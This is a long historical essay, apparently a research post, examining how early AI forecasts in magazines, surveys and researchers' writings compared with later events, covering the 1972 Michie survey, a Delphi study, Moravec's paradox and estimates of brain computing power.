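The first equation gives A − x = 12 and the second gives A + x = 24, so Ann is 18. But when someone gave STUDENT a ship's gross and net weights and asked for the weight of its cargo, a person had to type in that the cargo's weight was the difference. STUDENT then had to treat "net weight" and "its net weight" as the same thing. Minsky nevertheless thought the program was probably better than the average person at algebra word problems, which was generous given its small vocabulary and limited grammar.

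He ended with a forecast about self-improving programs. He argued that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had some understanding of how it solved problems and could recognise an improvement. Existing programs were "not quite smart enough" because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. He expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, but wrote, "It is hard to say how close we are to this threshold."

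This forecast is conditional and gives no date for either the condition or the result, so it has no lag. "Not quite" suggests he thought the threshold was fairly near, but he did not commit himself. Four years later, Life printed much the same idea with a timetable of months.

Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, published fifty years after the forecast, also removes a hedge. It quotes the passage but replaces several sentences with an ellipsis, including Minsky's statement that it was hard to say how close the threshold was. The extract keeps his remark that existing programs were not smart enough, so it is not badly misleading. But it reads more like a warning than the original, in which he also granted that readers might reasonably doubt that machines would ever be intelligent.

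### Caution in magazines that also ran bold stories

In October 1967, between its two bold features, Life published a cautious passage on whether a computer could learn as a brain does. Graham-Cumming (2026) quotes it in *The eerie interface of man and machine (Life Magazine, October 1967)*. According to the passage, equipment with even a twentieth of the brain's capacity would fill several barns, and no one would know how to connect it. A veteran programmer pointed out that people take 15 to 20 years to "program" their children. He said that such a machine, fed millions of facts a day for three years, might still answer that 2 and 2 make 5.

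Life correctly predicted that a wiring diagram of the brain would remain elusive "for a long time to come". As of late 2026, nobody has a complete one for a human brain. Life also saw the lack of a diagram as an obstacle, but developers built language models without one.

Science News, then called Science News Letter, also ran headlines that differed on whether computers could think. It published *Can Computers Think?* (April 1961) and then, about half a year after Life's first feature, *Electronic Computers Are Not “Think” Machines* (October 1961). It later ran *Machine ‘Thinks’ for Itself* (March 1964). A headline is weak evidence of what an article argued, but someone who saw only one of these would get the wrong idea of the magazine's coverage.

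In 1958 Time called computers "half-witted prodigies". The magazine's *The Goof Button* called them "incorrigible simpletons" before introducing a Raytheon machine that, according to its developer, could learn from its mistakes. In 1965 Time forecast, without qualification, that computers would translate television broadcasts.

### How the cautious and bold articles differed

The table leaves out the Newsweek and Wall Street Journal stories, because too little of their text is known.

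| Article | Main readers | Machines it drew on | Deadline | Chief qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, 1961 | General public | Computers at work, the perceptron | "Soon" | Scientists' doubts about creativity |
| Fortune, 1964 | Business people | Programs from several laboratories | 1974 to 1994 | "May", "or so" |
| Life, 1970 | General public | Shakey, during a change of computers | 1978 | Colleagues who wanted 15 years |
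| Asimov, 1964 | General public | Exhibits at the fair | 2014 | "I can guess" |
| Harper's, 1965 | General public | Pandemonium, a checkers program | None | The machines' failures |
| Scientific American, 1966 | Readers interested in science | Programs from MIT | None | "Hard to say how close" |
| Electronics, 1967 | Engineers | A block stacker, an unfinished vehicle | None for useful work | The researchers' own doubts |

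Access to the machines does not explain why some reports were cautious and others bold. Brad Darrach spent a lot of time with Shakey's team and wrote the boldest story, while the Electronics reporters wrote cautiously about a vehicle that did not yet exist. Audience explains a little more, since engineers would have noticed exaggeration, but the cautious reports in Harper's and the New York Times were written for general readers. Hedging does not distinguish the two groups either, because Burck's experts hedged nearly everything.

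The clearest difference is that the cautious writers, apart from Asimov, gave no deadlines for the abilities they discussed. That makes their record look better than it is, because later events cannot disprove a statement about the present such as "No computer can do this today." Eisenberg and the Electronics reporters were accurate about the 1960s, but they did not forecast that computers would take another fifty years to converse. For the most part, neither did other critics of the time, such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose objections were about what computers could do in principle.

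### Which forecasts people remember

Asimov's essay about 2014 is famous partly because its predictions did well. An essay that got everything wrong would have attracted less attention, or a different kind. According to The Appendix's *How the Space Age Imagined 2014* (2014), Asimov's essay went viral just after New Year's Day 2014, when readers could compare it with the world around them. io9's *50 years ago, Isaac Asimov predicted what 2014 would look like* calls the essay a mixed bag but the line about robots "dead-on", and Smithsonian magazine's *What Isaac Asimov Thought 2014 Would Look Like* praises "a few predictions".

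Almost any forecaster can look good if only the correct forecasts are counted. Someone who is right 4 percent of the time will still have 20 successes to cite after 500 forecasts. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded well-known futurists on all their forecasts that were clear enough to check, and the best scored 10 percent. One was widely said to be right 86 percent of the time, but Luu's figure for him was 7 percent.

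Selection also works in the opposite direction, making researchers as a group look rasher than they were. AI Impacts (2015), a page by a group that studies AI forecasts, explains that people who expect human-level AI in ten years have more reason to talk about it than people who expect it in a hundred. Publishers probably also prefer the more alarming claim. Surveys reduce this problem because they include people who would not otherwise have spoken up. The 1972 survey, in which most researchers expected to wait more than 20 years, had 63 respondents. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that this exceeds the total number of pre-2005 forecasts in one large collection of mostly public statements.

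Looking only at failed forecasts also exaggerates how optimistic researchers were, because forecasts with early dates fail first. Suppose that in 1970 five researchers forecast human-level machines by 1985 and five forecast them by 2050. In 2026, the first five have been proved wrong, but the other five can't be judged yet. Someone who studied only the failures would conclude that all researchers in 1970 expected success within 15 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* raises a similar objection to Armstrong and Sotala's use of failed forecasts to judge more recent ones.

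The cautious articles are also a selected sample. Harper's reprinted Eisenberg in 2024, Scientific American reprinted Minsky in 2016 and a blogger rescanned Life in 2026, each presumably because later events made the old text interesting. If a thousand stories about thinking machines appeared in these years, a patient searcher could find half a dozen cautious ones whether they made up 10 percent or 90 percent. Estimating the cautious share requires choosing stories without regard to what they claimed, as systematic studies of magazine coverage do. Muehlhauser, who studied forecasts rather than magazine stories, concluded that hype about AI probably peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate that hype because they rely on the best-known predictions.

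## Whether the optimism came from reporters or researchers

Reporters wrote the bold stories, but they attributed many of the forecasts to researchers, by name or as "scientists". Scholars disagree about which group did more to create the optimism. C. Dianne Martin, a computer scientist, mainly blamed journalists in *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993). Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore, who study media and technology, replied in *Imagining the thinking machine* (2020) that researchers had helped build the myth.

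### Martin's case against the newspapers

Martin used opinion polls and an analysis of newspaper articles. As Natale and Ballatore summarise the argument, a large part of the American public in the 1950s and early 1960s saw computers as "intelligent brains, smarter than people, unlimited, fast, mysterious, and frightening". Martin held that journalists had created this picture with misleading metaphors and technical exaggeration, while computer scientists tried to correct it. The myth weakened in the early 1970s, when computers became familiar at work, but it survived for at least another two decades, mostly as a fear.

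The phrase "awesome thinking machine" goes back to a national survey of about 3,000 adults that Robert Lee of IBM conducted in 1963. Lee found two sets of beliefs about computers, one that they were useful tools and the other that they were machines that thought for themselves and made people feel inferior. The two sets were largely independent, so a person could easily hold both.

Polls like this show what people believed but not where they got it from. Their beliefs could have come from newspapers, but also from films and science fiction, which had been full of thinking robots since the 1920s. Only some scientists tried to correct the picture. Howard Aiken told the Saturday Evening Post that computers could no more think than a stone. But Edmund Berkeley, who popularised the phrase "giant brains", was a founder of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society,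 and the researcher Herbert Simon announced in 1957 that machines could already think, learn and create.

### Natale and Ballatore's reply

Natale and Ballatore studied magazines in which researchers themselves wrote for a wider audience. They covered the years 1950 to 1975 and chose Scientific American and the British weekly New Scientist, which had many readers among scientists and engineers. They took 1,240 articles from Scientific American's index and found about 600 more by going through every issue of New Scientist from its launch in 1956. From each magazine they picked about 100 highly relevant articles, read them closely and found three recurring themes.

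Reporters and researchers both described machines using words and ideas from other fields, especially words for people and animals. In 1971 New Scientist ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" over a report about a robot with a sense of touch. The mathematician John Kemeny wrote in 1955 that there was "no conclusive evidence for an essential gap between man and a machine".

Another habit was to answer present failures with predictions of future success. A 1960 article suggested that AI might help find a cure for cancer, on the grounds that cancer could be defined as an error in a control system. In 1964 a contributor named Glanville wrote that within twenty years a single computer would "without doubt" be controlling traffic in the busier parts of British cities.

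The last theme was controversy. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a machine with as many vacuum tubes as the brain has cells would need a skyscraper to house it, the power of Niagara Falls to run it and all the water of the falls to cool it. Natale and Ballatore argue that such objections kept people talking about the myth instead of weakening it, much as quarrels between believers and sceptics have sustained parapsychology, the study of supposed paranormal powers.

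The study shows that researchers wrote bold claims under their own names. This refutes the idea that journalists invented the myth and scientists only resisted it. The study doesn't show how common such claims were, because Natale and Ballatore chose the articles for their relevance and don't report how many contained each theme. The 100 articles from Scientific American are only 8 percent of those they collected.

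Some of their examples are also weak evidence of excessive optimism. Toronto began controlling traffic lights by computer in 1963, and part of London followed in the late 1960s, so Glanville's forecast came true more than a decade early. They also cite Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, as an example of looking to the future, but he wrote only that better ways of representing knowledge about chess could have great consequences, and added that no single technique would bring about a "magic transformation". Natale and Ballatore ignore whether a claim was true, since they think historians should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. That is reasonable for a study of myths, but it means their second theme includes good forecasts as well as bad ones.

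Their argument about controversy has a different problem, since it is hard to think of any article about thinking machines that would count against the theory if praise and criticism both strengthen the myth.

The two studies used different material, so they are more compatible than they appear. Newspapers could have exaggerated what researchers said while researchers were also exaggerating in Scientific American. Finding out how much the press added requires knowing what researchers expected when they were not writing for the public.

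### What researchers told one another

Several researchers argued about what computers could do at a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes at length. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories and later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, had given a lecture on the limits of existing programs. John McCarthy objected that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false" because it was based on the computers of the day. Marvin Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he said it was still possible. He was willing to bet that the 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than people. Pierce asked how long they would have to wait.

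Claude Shannon told the same panel that Edward Moore, who had proposed the self-reproducing machines on the beach, once drew a chart of their colleagues' views on computers. The views ranged from considering computers "glorified slide rules" to thinking they were already close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon slightly on the optimistic side. Two years later, Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Minsky, by contrast, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime".

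Researchers were as divided as the magazines. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much military thinking on their own until 1980. He wanted people and computers to work as partners in the meantime, and thought the partnership might last 10 years or 500.

The only known survey from the period dates from 1972. Its 67 respondents were British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27 percent chose 20 years or less, 32 percent chose between 20 and 50 years, and 42 percent chose more than 50. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

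The most optimistic group in the survey expected human-level machines by 1992 and was clearly wrong. The middle group expected them by 2022. ChatGPT was released that year, but at the time it could not do the full range of an ordinary adult's mental work. The largest group, which expected to wait more than 50 years, was therefore right. People disagree about whether the best models of late 2026 are human-level, but those models came after the 50 years had passed.

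Michie published the results in Nature in February 1973. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the article explains little about the method and does not make clear whether Michie ran the survey. AI Impacts also writes that almost all respondents expected to wait more than twenty years, which conflicts with the 27 percent. The most likely explanation is that most of the 27 percent chose exactly 20 years and very few chose anything shorter.

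The sample was also small. Even if the 67 had been chosen at random, the share of all researchers expecting success within 20 years could have been anywhere from about 16 to 38 percent.

### The survey and the bold stories

Life's 1970 story gave two dates for a machine with average human intelligence: 1978, in the quotation that Minsky denied, and 1985, from unnamed colleagues. Both are earlier than 1992, so at least 73 percent of the people surveyed expected a later date. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly, the median respondent expected human-level machines in about 2014. Life reported that "many" researchers thought it would take 15 years. That may have been true of the people Brad Darrach spoke to, but it was not the usual view in the field two years later.

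A reporter could still get a bold forecast without inventing anything. Someone who called four of the survey's respondents at random would have had a 72 percent chance (1 − 0.73⁴) of reaching at least one who expected a human-level machine within 20 years. Optimists were even easier to find than this calculation suggests, because they included some of the most famous people in the field. A story could quote one of them accurately and still mislead readers about what most researchers thought.

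The survey is not conclusive evidence of what researchers believed in 1961 or 1964. By 1972 Simon's ten-year forecasts had failed and the ALPAC report had ended most American work on machine translation, so some respondents had probably become more cautious. Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser quotes, claimed that McCarthy started his Stanford project in 1963 with the "then-plausible" aim of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1972 McCarthy thought nobody knew how long it would take, because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. In a 1973 memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that machines would "ultimately" be able to do any intellectual task people can. He later told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

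Michie's own article, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), is another sign of the more cautious mood. Michie called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" for machine translation. He also explained why robots were harder to build than people assumed. An amateur chess player can see the depth of a grandmaster's game, but everyone is a grandmaster at walking around a room and picking things up, so nobody notices the skill involved.

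Life's talk of computers seizing control was one of the press's more sensational themes, but researchers also took the possibility quite seriously. The survey asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered considered it negligible, but most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (2023) describes a conference in the 1970s where Michie, McCarthy and eight others discussed the threats that machines with human-comparable intelligence might pose.

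Some researchers later admitted that they had exaggerated, and gave funding as a reason. Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune in 1982 that researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" in the years when grants were scarce. Reporters could hear the same inflated forecasts as funding agencies, so a reporter might repeat one without exaggerating it further.

### Forecasts for particular products

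Four researchers at Lockheed and Stanford Research Institute produced a more detailed set of forecasts. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) wrote that machines were "still remote" from intelligence as complex as human thought. But they asked experts when particular products would exist, and in July 1974 they presented the results to engineers in IEEE Spectrum.

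The researchers used the Delphi method, which is meant to combine expert opinions without letting the loudest person dominate. Forty-one AI experts answered a questionnaire anonymously. The researchers sent back a summary of the answers, and the experts could then revise their own. The three rounds took each expert about five hours in total.

The researchers acknowledged that some experts disliked the method and answered half-heartedly, and that others misjudged how much they knew. Real experts tended to rate themselves modestly and novices to inflate their knowledge, so most people ended up as "moderately expert" and it was difficult to give the best-informed answers more weight.

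The article describes nine products in detail and gives a date for the first prototypes of each. In the table, "early 1980s" ends in 1983 and "mid-1980s" in 1986. Since the forecasts were for prototypes, a convincing laboratory system is enough to fulfill one.

| Product | Prototype expected | What arrived | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot that uses sight to handle parts | About 1980 | General Motors robots that sorted castings by camera, 1981 | About 1 year |
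| Automatic identification by fingerprint, voice or face | Late 1970s | Police fingerprint computers, early 1980s | A few years at most |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s | Artificial heart, 1982; still no permanent artificial liver | None for the heart, at least 40 years for the liver |
| Order taker that understands spoken questions | About 1980 | Telephone systems for brokers and airlines, late 1990s | Nearly 20 years |
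| Typewriter that takes normal speech as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s | Microsoft's speech recogniser, 2017 | 31 years |
| Game player that can learn new games and reach master level | 1980 | AlphaZero, 2017 | 37 years |
| Tutor that comes close to a human teacher | Early 1980s | Tutors based on language models, 2023 | 40 years |
| System that gathers facts and draws its own conclusions | Early 1980s | Google's Deep Research, 2024 | 41 years |
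| Diagnostician that gets information directly from patients | About 1980 | Google's AMIE, which interviewed actors playing patients, 2024 | 44 years |

Some of these dates depend on how strictly one reads the description. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi, but its programmers had to code the rules, whereas the article describes a machine that people could teach as they would teach a human opponent. IBM could demonstrate a much weaker version of the typewriter by the forecast date, in the mid-1980s, but it required a pause after every dictated word. Stanford's MYCIN program recommended treatments for infections in the 1970s, but a doctor had to type in the patient's details.

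Even on a generous reading, most of the forecasts were decades too early, although they came from specialists answering anonymously, with no reporter to exaggerate their answers. The experts also knew that programs lacked the general knowledge needed to understand language. In the article, Firschein and colleagues gave the example of a driver who has run over a toy in a driveway: "it was your fault; it shouldn't have been there; it was nicked". No program knew enough to work out that the three uses of "it" refer to the accident, the toy and the driveway. Yet five of the six products that came at least 17 years late had to understand language.

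A separate workshop of engineers in San Francisco was even more optimistic. Its members agreed that all nine products were feasible and would probably be available within 15 years, by 1989. They said the same of four other products, including a "machine-animal symbiont" that would use an animal's eyes and brain to improve a machine.

Firschein and colleagues had warned about this kind of mistake, writing that people tend to "overestimate near-future possibilities and to underestimate longer term prospects". Their 1973 paper described human-level machines as remote, while their 1974 article was titled "Intelligent machines are on the way". The two are consistent, because a machine can be a useful product long before it can match a person. But a reader who saw only the 1974 title would not have known that Firschein and colleagues made this distinction.

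### I. J. Good's moving date

I. J. Good, who forecast the "explosion" of machine intelligence, had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Muehlhauser collects the dates Good predicted, which show how one researcher changed his mind.

| Written | What Good expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine able to design better machines | 1978 |
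| 1965 | A machine far beyond any human mind | By 2000, "more probable than not" |
| 1970 | The same | 1984 to 2004 |

The range for 1959 comes from Good's estimate of "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. The estimate assumed success within a century, which Good thought more likely than not.

Good explained his reasoning in 1962. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby for many times the cost, and a "baby Newton" for slightly more. They could educate this machine, teach it about its own workings and ask it to design a better one. Good put the cost at 10 to the power of 8.7, plus or minus 1, or about $50 million to $5 billion. Nobody knew how to build the first machine, so neither the cost nor the date rested on much evidence, and Good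 described the date as a guess.

Between 1962 and 1970, he moved his central date from 1978 to 1994, so the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24. This was a sensible response to slow progress, and he also went back to giving a range. But even the end of that range, 2004, was at least 22 years too early, since no machine in late 2026 far surpasses the best human minds in every intellectual activity.

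Good published these forecasts himself, so no journalist can have distorted them. The date he gave in 1962 matches the later date in the disputed quotation that Life printed eight years afterwards. His forecast shows that a respected mathematician could hold such a view, but it does not prove that the quotation is genuine.

### Thinking machines in the Turkish press

Reporters in countries with little AI research of their own had to rely on material from abroad. In *Yapay Zekânın Doğuşu ve Altın Çağında Türkiye Cumhuriyeti’nde Düşünen Makinelere Yönelik Algı*, Öz (2026) examined how Turkish newspapers and magazines covered thinking machines, mainly from 1956 to 1974. Öz searched national newspapers, popular science magazines, parliamentary records and state archives for terms such as "electronic brain", "automation" and "cybernetics" (the study of control and communication in animals and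 machines).

Turkish newspapers printed bold forecasts with dates even before the field of artificial intelligence had a name. In September 1950 Son Posta wrote that factories would have no manual labour within 20 years. A month later, Akşam described machines that would see, hear, touch, taste, smell, remember and talk. In 1957 Vatan reported that a computer at the University of London might discover the cause of cancer within two years, and that other electronic brains there were writing love letters.

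Much of this was translated from American or British material. In 1956 Milliyet ran an eight-part series by the American science writer Victor Cohn about life in 1999, including one instalment headed "Robots Will Replace People in Every Field". In February 1962 Cumhuriyet summarised a pamphlet by an American whose name it misspelled. This was almost certainly Donald Michael's *Cybernation*, which had just come out. According to Cumhuriyet, machines that could think as well as people would be taking over many kinds of work by 1980, though professors, doctors and lawyers would keep their jobs.

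Turkey had little automation, but many Turks worked in West German factories. In 1967 Turkish members of parliament warned that these workers could lose their jobs to German machines and return home, adding to unemployment in Turkey.

Turkish experts also contributed to the excitement. The mathematician Cahit Arf gave a public lecture in the 1958–59 academic year on whether machines could think and how they might do it. Ali İrtem, a member of an international cybernetics board, wrote in Milliyet in 1964 that self-organising machines would run companies and states. The next year he described an American poetry machine that could produce 150 poems a minute.

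Öz's examples show that the same claims and fears reached readers in Turkey, which had very few computers. They can't show the balance of the coverage, because Öz does not count how many articles were bold and how many were cautious. Öz concludes that the thinking machine remained an abstract idea for most of the Turkish public, while scientists saw it as a field to follow.

Readers could compare at least one promise with a working machine. In 1964 the magazine Akbaba reported that an electronic brain would mark the university entrance examinations of 33,690 candidates in a day, a job that took the examiners three months. In 1972 candidates sat the examination on 7 July and did not get their results until 1 September. The head of the examination board blamed the computer, which was too small and had too little memory.

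A few weeks later, Tuncay Saydam of Istanbul Technical University told Milliyet that people should stop calling computers "electronic brains", because the machines could not think for themselves and it was not yet possible to give them human intuition. The interviewer, Abdi İpekçi, noticed the word "yet" and asked whether such a machine might be built one day. Saydam replied that researchers were close and had already built machines that could teach themselves, although the work was still at an early stage.

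## Why the forecasts came too early, and what that says about later ones

Press exaggeration explains only part of the error, since the experts who answered Firschein and colleagues' anonymous questionnaire were also mostly decades too early. Possible reasons are that researchers read too much into their successes on toy problems, misjudged which human skills are hard to copy, or had computers that were far too slow.

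### Toy problems and the growth of search

In 1965 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, issued *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that infuriated many AI researchers. The paper described a pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation in which a program did well on simple cases, its makers forecast much more, and then progress slowed or stopped.

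In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems from school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but they were not. In 1957 Edwin Reifler expected that in about two years a machine would be able to read a whole printed page at a glance. Two years later Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who collected failed forecasts of this kind, reported an estimate of five more years. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard thought that such machines would, for the foreseeable future, read only very uniform material such as typewritten pages.

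Dreyfus compared researchers who reported progress to a man who climbs a tree and claims to be on his way to the moon. A later essay, *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012), credits Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake the "first step fallacy". An early success is a good sign only if the remaining problems resemble the ones the program can handle. In machine translation, Bar-Hillel had watched researchers solve many problems quickly and conclude that they were nearly finished, when they had solved the easiest ones and the few left were very hard.

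Search problems show how large the mistake can be. With ten choices at each step, a program that tries every sequence has to do ten billion times as much work on a fifteen-step problem as on a five-step one, though the longer problem looks only three times as hard. If computer speed doubled every 18 months, making up the difference would take 33 doublings, or about 50 years. Good rules of thumb that cut the choices at each step from ten to three would help far more, because they would leave only about 14 million fifteen-step sequences. An IBM 7090 could do that many additions in a little over a minute.

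The *Lighthill Report* (1973), a survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, named this "combinatorial explosion" as a general cause of the field's disappointments and said researchers had failed to recognise its implications. McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about it from the beginning, and that the whole purpose of rules of thumb was to reduce it. He had a point, since Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had built such rules into the Logic Theorist in 1956.

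But McCarthy also admitted that some published forecasts had been mistaken. He explained that from time to time somebody invents a general scheme, such as Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, and believes that any problem will fit it once the machine has the relevant knowledge. If the inventors had been right, McCarthy thought, machines might have met the deadlines. This seems a better explanation than Lighthill's. The researchers knew that search grows explosively, but they expected rules that limited it in one problem to limit it in others.

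Researchers at MIT kept search manageable by limiting what their programs had to deal with. In 1971 Terry Winograd finished SHRDLU, a program that held a typed conversation about blocks on a simulated table. It could work out what a pronoun referred to, carry out orders and answer questions about its own actions. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, researchers hoped its methods would lead to programs that understood language in general, but that did not happen. Winograd later said he had carefully scripted SHRDLU's famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable, even with blocks.

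Dreyfus thought the forecasts were wrong about more than their dates. A chess player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. The player first notices that part of the board looks promising or dangerous, then works through the possible moves there. Dreyfus believed a digital computer could work through moves but could not notice what was worth examining, and that it could not handle the ambiguity of ordinary language. He concluded that computers were close to the limit of what they could do.

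Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. He also pointed out that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. He enjoyed reporting that a chess program had since beaten Dreyfus.

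Papert was right about chess, since Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by the kind of counting that Dreyfus had thought insufficient. Dreyfus was right that written rules would not be enough for language, but the programs that eventually succeeded still run on digital computers. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's 1965 paper largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and reads its claims about "digital computers" as claims about the programming methods of the time. That reading is generous, because Dreyfus wrote in his summary that major progress in the difficult areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort".

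The first-step fallacy also gives a forecaster little help in advance. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose only 41 feet in 1926, yet it was a step towards the moon. The perceptron of 1958 could barely tell left from right, yet it was an ancestor of today's language models. SHRDLU was far more impressive but proved a dead end. Toy problems explain why researchers were overconfident, but in 1970 nobody could have told from the demonstrations alone which approach would lead to later advances.

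### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level in checkers or on intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had improved seeing and moving for about a billion years, so people do them superbly without noticing the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it seems hard because people are still bad at it.

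If Moravec was right, the early forecasters made a natural mistake. They thought proving theorems was the hard part, so once a program could do that, they expected machines to recognise a chair and walk around it soon after.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared growing computer power to a flood that had reached the foothills, and predicted that it would cover the peaks within another half century.

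Later events fit this picture only partly, and how well they fit depends on the examples chosen. Computers mastered chess well before they could name objects in photographs, and robots still cannot grease an unfamiliar car. But machines could converse fluently in 2022, four years before they settled famous mathematical conjectures, although Moravec had ranked social interaction as far harder than theorem proving. His defenders could reply that typed conversation is only a small part of social interaction, and that programs had proved easy theorems since 1956.

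The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find both kinds of task uninteresting and seldom discuss them.

Leaving out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, can have a very large effect. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Half of the tasks that are easy for people are then easy for machines, and so are half of the tasks that are hard for people, so difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for machines. If researchers ignore the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining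 task fits the paradox because it is easy for one and hard for the other.

Narayanan's objection counts against the claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) defends the weaker claim that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for AI. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but could not match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

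The weaker claim is enough to explain much of what went wrong. Forecasters judged machines' progress by how hard their achievements would have been for a person, which was a poor measure. But this doesn't explain why Simon's forecast that a computer would prove an important theorem came true 59 years late, since the paradox implies that this kind of reasoning is easy for machines.

### The computing-power estimate

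Moravec also thought that AI researchers had been working with absurdly small computers. To estimate how small, he started with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

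10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives

10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions a second

According to Moravec, the typical computer available to an AI program from 1960 to 1990 ran at about one MIPS, or a million instructions a second. It was therefore too slow by a factor of 10⁸. Closing that gap would take about 27 doublings in speed, or 40 years at 18 months per doubling. Someone who made this calculation in 1970 would have expected suitable hardware in about 2010. At the same rate, computers would have become only about 40 times faster in the eight years given in Life's disputed quotation.

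The doublings did not reach AI researchers for a long time. One MIPS cost millions of dollars in the 1960s and $1,000 in 1990, but the field used the savings to give more people their own computers. Moravec pointed to chess as an exception, because companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for the publicity. After 1990, the power available to each AI program doubled about every year. Programs that could read most printed text had appeared by then, about 30 years after Reifler's deadline.

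Moravec thought chess also supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a three-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate, and he found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But there is no independent reason to choose a thirtieth, so the agreement is weak evidence for his estimate.

The calculation leaves out the program. McCarthy, who had been Moravec's adviser at Stanford, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed new ideas. Speed alone would not have been enough for the programs of 1970 to meet the forecasts. With ten choices at each step, a machine 10⁸ times as fast can search only eight steps further. Extra computing power helped much more later because programs could use it to learn from examples.

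It also leaves out the computation needed for learning. OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. A computer running at Moravec's figure for the brain would have needed about a century to do that. Moravec partly foresaw this, since he expected factories to train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots. Such a computer could have trained GPT-3 in about five weeks. Reaching 1,000 times the power takes ten more doublings, which moves the date that someone would have calculated in 1970 from about 2010 to about 2025.

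The estimate of the brain's computing power is too uncertain for this close match to mean much. Every factor of ten in the estimate shifts the date by five years, and Moravec's own figure rose a hundredfold. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his expectations changed.

| When he made the estimate | Operations a second to match the brain | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|
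| 1974 | 10¹² | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | 2020 to 2030, for $10,000 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

In 1978 he was still suggesting that machines might equal people within about a decade. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* estimated that computers needed to be a million times more powerful and concluded that electronics could close that gap in ten years. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a millionfold increase would take 30 years, so the forecast relied on someone spending a great deal of money.

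The last forecast in the table was about right. In 2022 a graphics card that did around 80 trillion (8 × 10¹³) operations a second went on sale for $1,600. But a home computer with one of these cards is not a human-level machine, so matching the brain's estimated speed is not enough.

In an exchange with Hans Moravec (Hanson and Moravec 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the power of the typical researcher's computer. If it did, the field could speed up greatly by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. This was a good question in 1998, when Moravec's explanation, that cheap computers had held the field back, was hard to test. Since then, a few companies have concentrated enormous computing power on a few models, and the rapid results support his explanation.

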